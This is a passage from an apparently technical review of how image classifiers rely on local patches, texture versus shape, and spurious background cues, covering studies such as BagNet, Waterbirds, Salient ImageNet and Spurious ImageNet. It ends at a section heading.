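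Another experiment changed what single filters respond to without removing any information the classifier could use. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 feature maps of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each map with a weighted sum of all of them. The number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, but the network's predictions need not change, because the next layer can reverse the rotation.

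In the water-bird example, the filters for the head and the body have average responses of 1 and 2 and weights of 6 and 1, which give a logit of 8. If we replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, neither new filter corresponds to a part of the bird. The new averages are 2.12 and −0.71. With weights of 4.95 and 3.54, the logit is still 8 and the class activation map is the same in every cell. A map with a clear highlight on the head is therefore no evidence that the network has a filter for heads.

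In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu tried to make each filter correspond to one part of an object. They added a loss that rewards a filter for responding at a single place in images of one class and staying inactive for all other classes. The training data had no part labels. In a 16-layer network trained on six kinds of animal, one class at a time, the average score for how consistently a filter matched one part rose from 0.50 to 0.77.

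Most of the filters responded to the animals' heads and not to other parts. This fits the idea that heads are the most discriminative part of many animals, but the added loss may also have favoured them, because it rewards compact responses specific to one class, and a head meets both conditions better than a torso does. With the added loss, accuracy for the same network and animals fell from 98.7% to 95.4% when the network had to recognise one class at a time, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to choose among all six.

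### Synthesising an image for a class

Another method, activation maximisation, produces an image for a chosen class from random noise. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the class score, then adjusts the pixels to raise the score. It repeats this many times while the network's weights stay fixed. A constraint that keeps neighbouring pixels similar prevents the result from looking like noise.

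Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, used this kind of synthesis to check whether a network had learned the right features for a class. The images synthesised for "dumbbell" showed weights with arms attached, probably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting them. If so, an arm is a discriminative feature of the class.

The picture shows that arms can raise the score for "dumbbell", but not how much they matter in any real photograph. The network might still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. Finding out would require removing the arms from real photographs, or training a classifier whose evidence can be traced to particular pixels.

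### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a classifier in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with 1 × 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. This limited the receptive field of each cell in the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. They called the networks BagNets, after older "bag-of-features" methods that count local features and ignore where they occur.

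A BagNet computes a score for every class from each patch alone, averages the scores over all the patches and applies softmax. Class activation mapping uses the same arithmetic, but each cell of a BagNet's map depends only on its own small patch. The map therefore shows where the evidence came from to within 17 or 33 pixels.

With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, which each cover only 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. These results show that a classifier can name most ImageNet photographs without any information about how the patches fit together. They don't show that one patch is enough, because the network uses patches from the whole image.

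Some of the most informative patches were not on the object. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Other patches explained some of the network's mistakes. Text was the main evidence for book jackets, so the network confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. The edges of cucumber slices made it label a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and VGG-16 also misclassified this photograph.

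A BagNet cannot detect whether the parts form an object. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. They then looked for signs that ordinary networks behave the same way.

One test scrambled the images with an algorithm that preserves many local features but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. But the algorithm creates images by matching the statistics of a network's hidden responses, which favours VGG-16. It does not work for ResNets, so the same test could not be run on them.

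Another experiment tested whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to a class's logit. The researchers covered separate squares one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the sum with the change from covering all the squares at once. In a BagNet, the two values are identical if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they were similar for squares more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions.

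The team also used BagNet maps to predict which areas matter to other networks. They covered the 100 most important 8 × 8 squares, about 13% of the image, and measured the average probability those networks still assigned to the leading class.

| Network tested | Squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet | Squares chosen by the best of four standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
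| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Lower values mean that the covered squares mattered more. The BagNet map came from a different network, yet it identified important areas better than methods with full access to the network under test. Ordinary networks therefore use much of the same local evidence as BagNet. But the two deepest networks, with 169 and 152 layers, lost less confidence than the others, which suggests that they also use larger structures.

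BagNet results also suggest that one outstanding part does not always decide the class. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at some thresholds. At those thresholds, the number of patches in favour of a class was almost as informative as the size of their scores. Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks rely on many relatively weak local features. The peaks in a heatmap can hide this reliance on many features.

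### When shape and texture conflict

A small patch can contain texture, such as an animal's fur, but also shape, such as the curve of its ear. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues published an influential experiment suggesting that networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually classified these images by shape, while the networks usually classified them by texture.

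Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, describe how the test works. It has 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 images that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of images for which the network names the shape's class and n_t the number for which it names the texture's class. All other answers drop out. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose texture in 77% of the answers that counted. The basic result still recurs: *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found, on a similar test with smaller images, that standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

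The score does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape's label for 8% of images and the texture's for 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could give any ImageNet label, Kim and colleagues found that they gave the shape's label for 4% of the test images and the texture's for 21%, and neither for about three quarters. When the researchers limited the answers to the test's classes, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Texture's share of the answers that matched either cue thus fell from roughly 84% to 60%, with the same images and networks.

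The images cause further problems. Some shapes almost disappear under the texture, and people often disagreed about which texture they saw. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. Since networks average over all positions, the texture's class gets evidence from a much larger area than the shape's class. Participants in the original study answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

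Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the network ranks the correct class among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost exactly neutral. This score indicates that the network can use either cue when it is clear and typical of the class. It doesn't show which cue the network uses in an ordinary photograph that contains both.

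### Preference and reliance

A network can prefer a cue without depending on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that cues contribute additively to the difference between the logits for "cat" and "elephant", and that in photographs of cats, fur adds 3 and the outline adds 2. In a cat-shaped image with elephant skin, the skin contributes −3 and the outline 2, for a total of −1, so the network classifies the image as "elephant". Over many such images, the conflict test would show a complete preference for texture.

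With the fur removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network gives "cat" a probability of 88% from the outline alone. With the outline removed instead, it gives "cat" 95% from the fur. Because both answers are correct, a removal test would suggest that the network depends on neither cue. The removal test shows whether what remains is enough, whereas the conflict test shows which cue is stronger when they disagree.

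The two tests can even give opposite results. If fur distinguishes cats and dogs from elephants, but only the outline distinguishes cats from dogs, the network may still classify every cat outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Yet removing the outline from ordinary photographs would leave the network guessing between cat and dog, while removing the fur might barely reduce its accuracy.

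### Removing shape or texture

Burgert and colleagues ran a removal test on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes. They cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and they removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

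| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely strongly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Neither network design nor training fully explains the results, since the same architecture did much better with modern training, but a modern EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

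Shuffling removes shape, but the cuts between tiles also create edges that the original photograph did not contain. Tiles in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window, the size of the largest BagNet patch, would fit inside a single tile at only about 2% of positions. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from these artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their transformations can introduce such artefacts and that none removes a feature completely.

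Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, raise the more basic objection that accuracy may fall sharply either because the network depends on a feature or because the transformation has destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the classes. There is no obvious way to work out what amount of blur is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling.

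They estimated this damage without using the networks under test. First they described every image by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions. Then they calculated J, the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them, in a space fitted to the unaltered images. Their index is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

An SDI of 0 means the classes are as easy to separate as before, and higher values mean more damage. The researchers blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths, then compared the two at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

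The calibration may not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both transformations. Warping avoids the artificial edges that shuffling creates, and ordinary blur weakens outlines more than the edge-preserving filter does. Even before any matching by SDI, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping at one typical strength of each. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. The index also depends on the chosen measurements. If these exaggerate the damage from warping, the method compares a mild warp with a severe blur. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations, networks and images they tested.

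Neither removal study therefore settles whether shape or texture matters more to convolutional networks in general. The ranking depends on how researchers remove each feature, and local shape and texture are hard to separate in a small patch. The fine markings on the water bird's head, for example, could count as either.

Comparing the effect of one transformation on different kinds of image avoids part of this problem. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on other collections, reducing texture harmed performance most on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates form repeating patterns. Removing colour harmed performance most on medical images, including photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue. These differences fit the earlier account that the classes determine which features are discriminative.

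## When the background helps to tell the classes apart

The loss does not distinguish the bird from the water in the photograph. If ripples help to predict the species, training strengthens the weight on the ripple filter, as it would for any other useful filter.

A background can even have an advantage, because it often covers more cells than the distinctive part of the object. Suppose that ripples and head markings both identify a species perfectly. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the ripple filter has a response of 2 in 40 cells, and the head filter has a response of 20 in one cell. The averages are 1.63 and 0.41, so after pooling the ripples are the stronger feature by a factor of four. In the earlier linear example, contributions to the margin grew with the square of a feature's strength, so here the ripples would contribute 16 times as much as the head. (The numbers are invented, and in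 a real network the filters change too.)

Researchers call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. To measure how much a network relies on such features, they need photographs in which the object and the background vary independently.

### Exchanging the backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made such photographs from ImageNet. They grouped 370 of its classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). The resulting collection, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test photographs for each broad class. They then cut out the objects with a program called GrabCut and pasted them onto other backgrounds.

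They also removed the object from images by covering the box around it with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided neural networks that fill gaps in pictures, because such a network might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

Networks trained only on backgrounds correctly classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs, compared with 11% by chance. A small part of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered box, which gives a rough indication of the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without natural backgrounds, still correctly classified about 23% of the background images.

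These networks were trained only on backgrounds. The next table covers two ordinary 50-layer networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
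| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The researchers measured reliance on the background as the difference between the second and third rows. This was 6 to 14 percentage points for the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. The second row controls for the effect of cutting and pasting, which lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained network in the table by 14 points even when the new background suited the object. Making the background random lowered it by another 6. If the researchers had compared the third row directly with the original photographs, they would have attributed all 20 points to the background.

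The two networks are about equally accurate on random backgrounds. The one trained on ImageNet seems less dependent on backgrounds only because it gains less from a suitable one. Xiao and colleagues tested whether its finer classes could explain this, since learning to tell 144 kinds of animal and object apart should make a network rely more on the objects. They left the question open after finding that finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and that sixteen times as much training data made no noticeable difference.

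For 87.5% of the cut-out objects in the same work, at least one background made a network trained on the nine classes name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds. The most misleading insect background misled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects, but few backgrounds were nearly as effective.

Xiao and colleagues also concluded that about 35% of the images require their background, meaning that the network classified the original photograph correctly but not the same object on a random background. That figure is probably too high, because the measure doesn't separate the effect of changing the background from the effect of pasting the object onto a new one. The network scored 86.0% on original photographs, 73.8% on suitable backgrounds and 53.6% on random ones, so more than a third of the total drop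 occurred even when the new background was suitable.

### Training on random backgrounds

If classifiers rely on the background because certain objects tend to appear with certain backgrounds in the training data, breaking that link should remove the reliance, even if the network and the loss stay the same. Xiao and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of ImageNet-9.

| Training images | Original test photographs | Suitable backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background only |
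|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Pasted onto suitable backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Pasted onto random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |

When the network was trained on images with random backgrounds, it did equally well on suitable and random backgrounds, and scored little above chance on backgrounds alone. This is strong evidence that the network relies on backgrounds because the training data pairs them with particular classes.

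The treatment lowered accuracy on the original photographs by almost 13 points, but most of that loss comes from training on pasted images. A network trained on objects pasted onto suitable backgrounds also lost 11 points, so only about 2 points come from giving up the background as a clue.

### Newer networks

In 2020, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. The trend still looked encouraging, because their accuracy was improving faster on random backgrounds than on suitable ones, narrowing the gap.

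Larger and more varied training data has not closed the accuracy gap between suitable and random backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested three image encoders trained on captioned pictures, fitting a linear classifier on top of each with the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points on suitable backgrounds and by 17 to 19 on random ones, a gap of 11 to 12 points. That is only slightly smaller than the gap of 13 to 22 points for the 2020 networks trained on the nine classes.

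*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a larger gap for transformers with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, than for standard convolutional networks or transformers trained only on ImageNet with modern methods. The paper's own model, which finds the object and hides the rest of the image before classifying it, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

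The same work shows why a heatmap confined to the object does not rule out reliance on the background. In one test, models had to name bird species whose usual backgrounds had changed. Some processed the whole image and then kept only the cells over the bird. Even when given the bird's true outline, these models stayed at about 76% accuracy, while the model that hid the background before processing the image reached 86.2%. By the last layer, the cells over the bird also contain information about its surroundings. Background cells can likewise contain information about the object. In vision transformers, Karjauv found the correct class in background cells in about 90% of images, but far less often after covering the object.

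Tests on ordinary photographs may understate how much classifiers rely on the background. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that ImageNet's objects tend to be large and central, and that spurious cues in the background tend to be stronger where the object's own features are smaller. It introduced a test set, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, to study this. An earlier collection, Hard ImageNet by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, includes object outlines for classes with strong spurious cues.

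### Waterbirds

For a controlled test, most researchers use Waterbirds, a dataset built with a link of known strength between objects and backgrounds, unlike ImageNet. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut the birds out of the 200-species collection along their outlines and pasted them onto photographs of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. The classifier only has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

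| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, out of four, and an average weighted by each group's share of the training data. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on its worst group but still average 95%.

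After one pass through the training images, a ResNet-50 was close to that, with an average accuracy of 93.8% and 6.7% in the worst group. After 300 passes, its average was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy 60.0%. By then it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so what it learned for many of the exceptions must not have carried over to new birds. This matches the pattern Puli and colleagues found in their artificial data, where a classifier used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the rest.

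The exceptions still have a large effect on worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50 with and without the 240 birds on the wrong background, which make up 5% of the images. Worst-group accuracy was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without. Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0% with them, which suggests that the result depends a lot on training settings. Even without the exceptions, accuracy was well above zero, so the network used the bird to some extent when the background alone would have been enough to tell the training classes apart.

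They also tested large general-purpose models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy in its worst group, and SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a text prompt, reached 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6%, although its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. The background may not explain all of these errors. CLIP's accuracy over the whole test set was only 60.0%, so it may also have failed to identify which species count as waterbirds.

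### Unexpected cues in heatmaps

Waterbirds tests for a cue that the researchers planted. In a real image collection, researchers may not know which cues to look for, and heatmaps can help find them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that computes a statistical summary of the small patches in each area of an image and feeds it to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older method.

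The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model. At each step, every unit divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit's share is 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 3 and 1. The pixel values in the heatmap add up to the class score.

The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Until then nobody had noticed that the tag appeared mainly on horse pictures. The researchers then edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag, it no longer recognised a horse, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, it classified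 the car as a horse. The network's output hardly changed when they removed the tag.

This example therefore involves an older method, not a convolutional network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the older method was more susceptible partly because it has separate weights for different areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn a mark that always appears in the same corner.

They did find a spurious cue in the network too, but only by sorting its heatmaps automatically. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

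- compute a heatmap for every image of a class,
- shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size,
- group similar ones by spectral clustering,
- look for groups that stand clearly apart from the others, and inspect those.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, this produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, tags in portrait images, and tags in landscape images. For the network, the class "aeroplane" stood out. It needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels, which usually added plain blue strips to the aeroplane images. The heatmaps showed that the network was using these strips, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The team had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

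Sorting works only if a cue appears in similar places in many images, as a tag or a border does. It doesn't work for a bird feeder, which can be anywhere in the image.

### Sorting features into core and spurious

Another approach starts from the network's filters. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the features of such robust networks easier to interpret. For each class, they ranked the network's 2,048 final features by their average contribution to the class's logit, which is a feature's average response multiplied by its weight for that class. They kept the top five features for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs.

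Paid online workers then judged what each feature responded to. They saw the five images that activated the feature most strongly, their heatmaps, and versions altered to activate it even more. The altered images helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

Five workers judged each feature. A feature counted as core if most of them thought it belonged to the main object, and as spurious if most chose the background or a separate object. The workers judged 160 features to be spurious, in 93 of the 232 classes. The researchers had chosen many of the 232 classes because networks did especially well or badly on them, so the share of classes with spurious features may differ in ImageNet as a whole.

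Workers judged five images per feature, and Singla and Feizi applied each judgement to the 65 training images of the class in which that feature was strongest. They used the feature's heatmap to mark the relevant region in each image. When other workers compared the strongest and weakest of these images, they saw the same thing highlighted for 152 of the 160 spurious features. The finished dataset has 52,521 images.

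The researchers then tested ordinary networks by adding random noise to these regions and measuring the fall in accuracy. Noise disturbs a region without leaving an unnatural black hole. One of the clearest results was for a real water bird, the drake (a male duck). A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for any of the core features, such as the head.

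Drakes are an extreme case, but in 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. Averaged over all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

The test has limits. It uses the images in which a feature is strongest, so the water may matter less in a typical photograph of a drake. The regions are soft heatmaps, and one centred on the water may also cover part of the duck. A small fall after adding noise to the head also doesn't show that the network ignores the head, since the water may be enough on its own.

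### Cues that are enough by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for a more serious kind of reliance. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it makes the network predict the class even when the object is absent, as when the network classifies an image of a bird feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

A single filter often responds to several things, so they looked for combinations of filters. For each training image of a class, they listed how much every final feature contributed to the class's logit. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns in which these lists varied most between images. The logit is exactly a constant plus the contributions of these components. For hummingbirds, the second component picked out bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the training photographs.

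The researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase a component's value, to see what the component responds to without the influence of a real photograph. They did this for 128 components per class, again with a robust network, and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person then marked a component as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training images with the highest values all contained that thing, and the Grad-CAM maps mostly missed the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 of the 1,000 classes.

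The strongest part of the study is its check on real photographs, for which the team searched OpenImages for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Ordinary networks labelled graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala" and, in two pictures, bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also labelled many fountains as "fireboat", because jets of water appear more often with fireboats in the training set. An ordinary accuracy test can reveal the fireboat error because its images include fountains, but it can't reveal the error with empty feeders, which it never includes.

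Spurious ImageNet contains 75 pictures for each of 100 features, and each picture shows the feature without the object that the class is named for. A network's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a real example of the class than for a picture with only the feature. A perfect network would score 1.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | First trained on a larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes |
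|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

In the larger collection, bird feeders and eucalyptus have classes of their own, so they should no longer count as evidence for hummingbirds or koalas. The scores improved, but even networks that kept the larger set of classes reached only 0.931 and 0.943. The scores come from deliberately difficult images, each of which at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified.

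Because the components add up to the logit, the researchers could also remove a cue without retraining. Their method, SpuFix, sets a spurious component's contribution to zero whenever it is positive. This raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763, which confirms that the components influence its answers. Newer networks improved much less; ConvNeXt-L, for example, rose from 0.803 to 0.819.

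The same cues appear in later systems. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a transformer's "freight car" response to features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Removing one spurious feature in each of seven classes raised the score from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. *SpurLens* (2025) measured how much the presence of a related object helps multimodal language models, which describe images in words, to recognise another. For the tench, the most helpful cue (a net, a dock, reeds or a fishing rod) made a difference of 5 to 22 points across five models. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each is the largest among up to 32 candidate cues, measured on sets of 50 images.

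### When context is legitimate evidence

People also use context to recognise objects. Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. They suspect that networks rely on the background more than people do, since most ImageNet photographs contain a recognisable object, but they did not test people.

A classifier can be right to use the background. Among the Waterbirds training images with water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 1,057 to 184, or 5.7 to 1. If the bird is too blurred to identify, "waterbird" is the best answer. If its plumage is clearly visible and is 100 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, the odds become about 17 to 1 for "landbird". A classifier that weighted both kinds of evidence correctly would use the water and still recognise nearly every clearly visible landbird. The network's 60.0% accuracy in the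 worst group suggests that it gives the background too much weight or has learned too little about the birds.

How much weight the background should get also depends on where the classifier will be used. In the Waterbirds test set, the background carries no information about the type of bird, so even the sensible guess about the smudge is no longer justified. The link between ducks and water is more stable than the link between a class and a copyright tag, which depends on who took the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an image came from, and then did badly at other hospitals.

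Whether a label is an error also depends on the permitted answers. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 names, and "bird feeder" is not among them, so "hummingbird" may be the most reasonable choice for an empty feeder, even though it is a poor name for one. High confidence in that choice is harder to defend, and calling a visible bee a hummingbird is wrong.

The line between an object and its context is sometimes unclear. In Salient ImageNet, workers judged all five features spurious for the classes "space bar", "seatbelt" and "miniskirt". But a space bar is hard to recognise without the keys around it, and a network that ignored them would probably classify it less accurately.

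When Neuhaus and colleagues removed spurious features from their robust network, its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They regard this as rather positive, because several of the new errors were on images the network had previously classified correctly for the wrong reason. In classes such as "balance beam" and "puck", the cropped test image often does not contain the object, so a person would also have to rely on the gymnast or the ice rink to name the class.

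## Whether different training widens the evidence a classifier uses

If a classifier relies on a bird's head because the head alone brings the loss close to zero, training that keeps the loss high when the head is missing should make it use more of the bird. Several groups have changed training in ways that test this, although most were trying to improve object boxes or accuracy.

### Hiding the strongest evidence

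In the earlier example with two redundant features, hiding the strong one lowers the margin from 5 to 0.5 and raises the residual from 0.007 to 0.38, which makes the gradient for the weak feature about 56 times larger. If training hides the strong feature often enough, the weak one should keep growing until it can identify the class by itself.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes three methods that use this idea. Hide-and-Seek divides each training photograph into a grid and blanks out squares at random. The water bird's head disappears on some passes through the data, and the network has to name the species from what is left. Many of the hidden squares contain only water, because the method doesn't take into account which parts of the image the network uses.

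Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) puts two classifiers on top of the same network. It uses a class activation map from the first to find the highest-scoring region, erases that region from an internal feature map, and trains the second to identify the class from the remaining cells. The attention-based dropout layer (ADL) does something similar without a second classifier. In some training steps it blanks the highest-scoring cells, and in others it multiplies the feature map by the scores to emphasise those cells.

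ACoL and ADL erase cells in the feature map rather than pixels in the image. Since neighbouring cells have overlapping receptive fields, a cell beside the erased one may still contain information about the head, and the network may use that instead of the body.

CutMix cuts a rectangle from one training image, pastes it into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. If the rectangle covers a quarter of the picture, the target is 0.75 for the original class and 0.25 for the other. The loss is then lowest when the two logits differ by log 3, or about 1.1, so if they differ by 5, the gradient reduces the difference. If the rectangle covers the bird's head, the target for that bird's species is still 0.75, so the network has to find evidence in the body and water. But if the pasted rectangle shows only water, the target for the species in its source image is still 0.25, which teaches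 the network to link water with that species.

The fifth method in the comparison, self-produced guidance (SPG), trains the network without hiding anything. It uses the network's own scores to label positions as foreground, background or unsure, and uses the resulting masks as extra training targets.

None of these methods requires the new evidence to be on the bird. With the head hidden, the loss falls just as much whether the network uses the feathers or the ripples.

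### Why labels cannot always separate an object from its background

Choe and colleagues argue that image-level labels can leave this ambiguity unresolved however good the method is. They treat a photograph as a collection of small patches and assume, in the method's favour, that it has the exact probability of the class given each kind of patch. The method then marks every patch for which that probability exceeds a threshold. They prove that some threshold marks the object perfectly only if every kind of patch on the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as any kind of patch in the background.

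Their example is a duck's feet and the water around it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Patch | Number in duck photographs | Number in other photographs | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 490 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Water | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Webbed feet | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |

Any threshold low enough to include a duck's feet also includes the water. The feet rank below the water because geese and gulls have webbed feet too. Choe and colleagues attribute the ranking to the rarity of feet in duck photographs, but rarity alone doesn't explain it. If webbed feet appeared only in duck photographs, the probability of a duck given webbed feet would be 1, however rarely they appeared.

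Adding 1,000 water patches from photographs without ducks would lower the probability for water to 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would then separate the duck from its background. Training on random backgrounds changes the data in much the same way. Choe and colleagues also suggest adding duck photographs in which the feet are visible.

The proof covers methods that score patches by the probability of the class, as class activation maps approximately do. A method that also assumes objects are compact, or usually near the centre, might do better, but that assumption doesn't come from the labels. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the more general point that images and labels do not always contain enough information to determine which cue a model should use.

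In practice, researchers had been supplying some of the missing information through their choice of settings. Each erasing method has settings for how much to hide and how often, as well as the usual threshold for drawing boxes. According to Choe and colleagues, the Hide-and-Seek researchers chose their threshold by looking at a few results, and the SPG researchers searched over a grid of values. The Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL papers also compared settings on the test images, which are labelled with boxes. All these methods therefore used location labels indirectly, to different degrees.

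### Five methods under equal conditions

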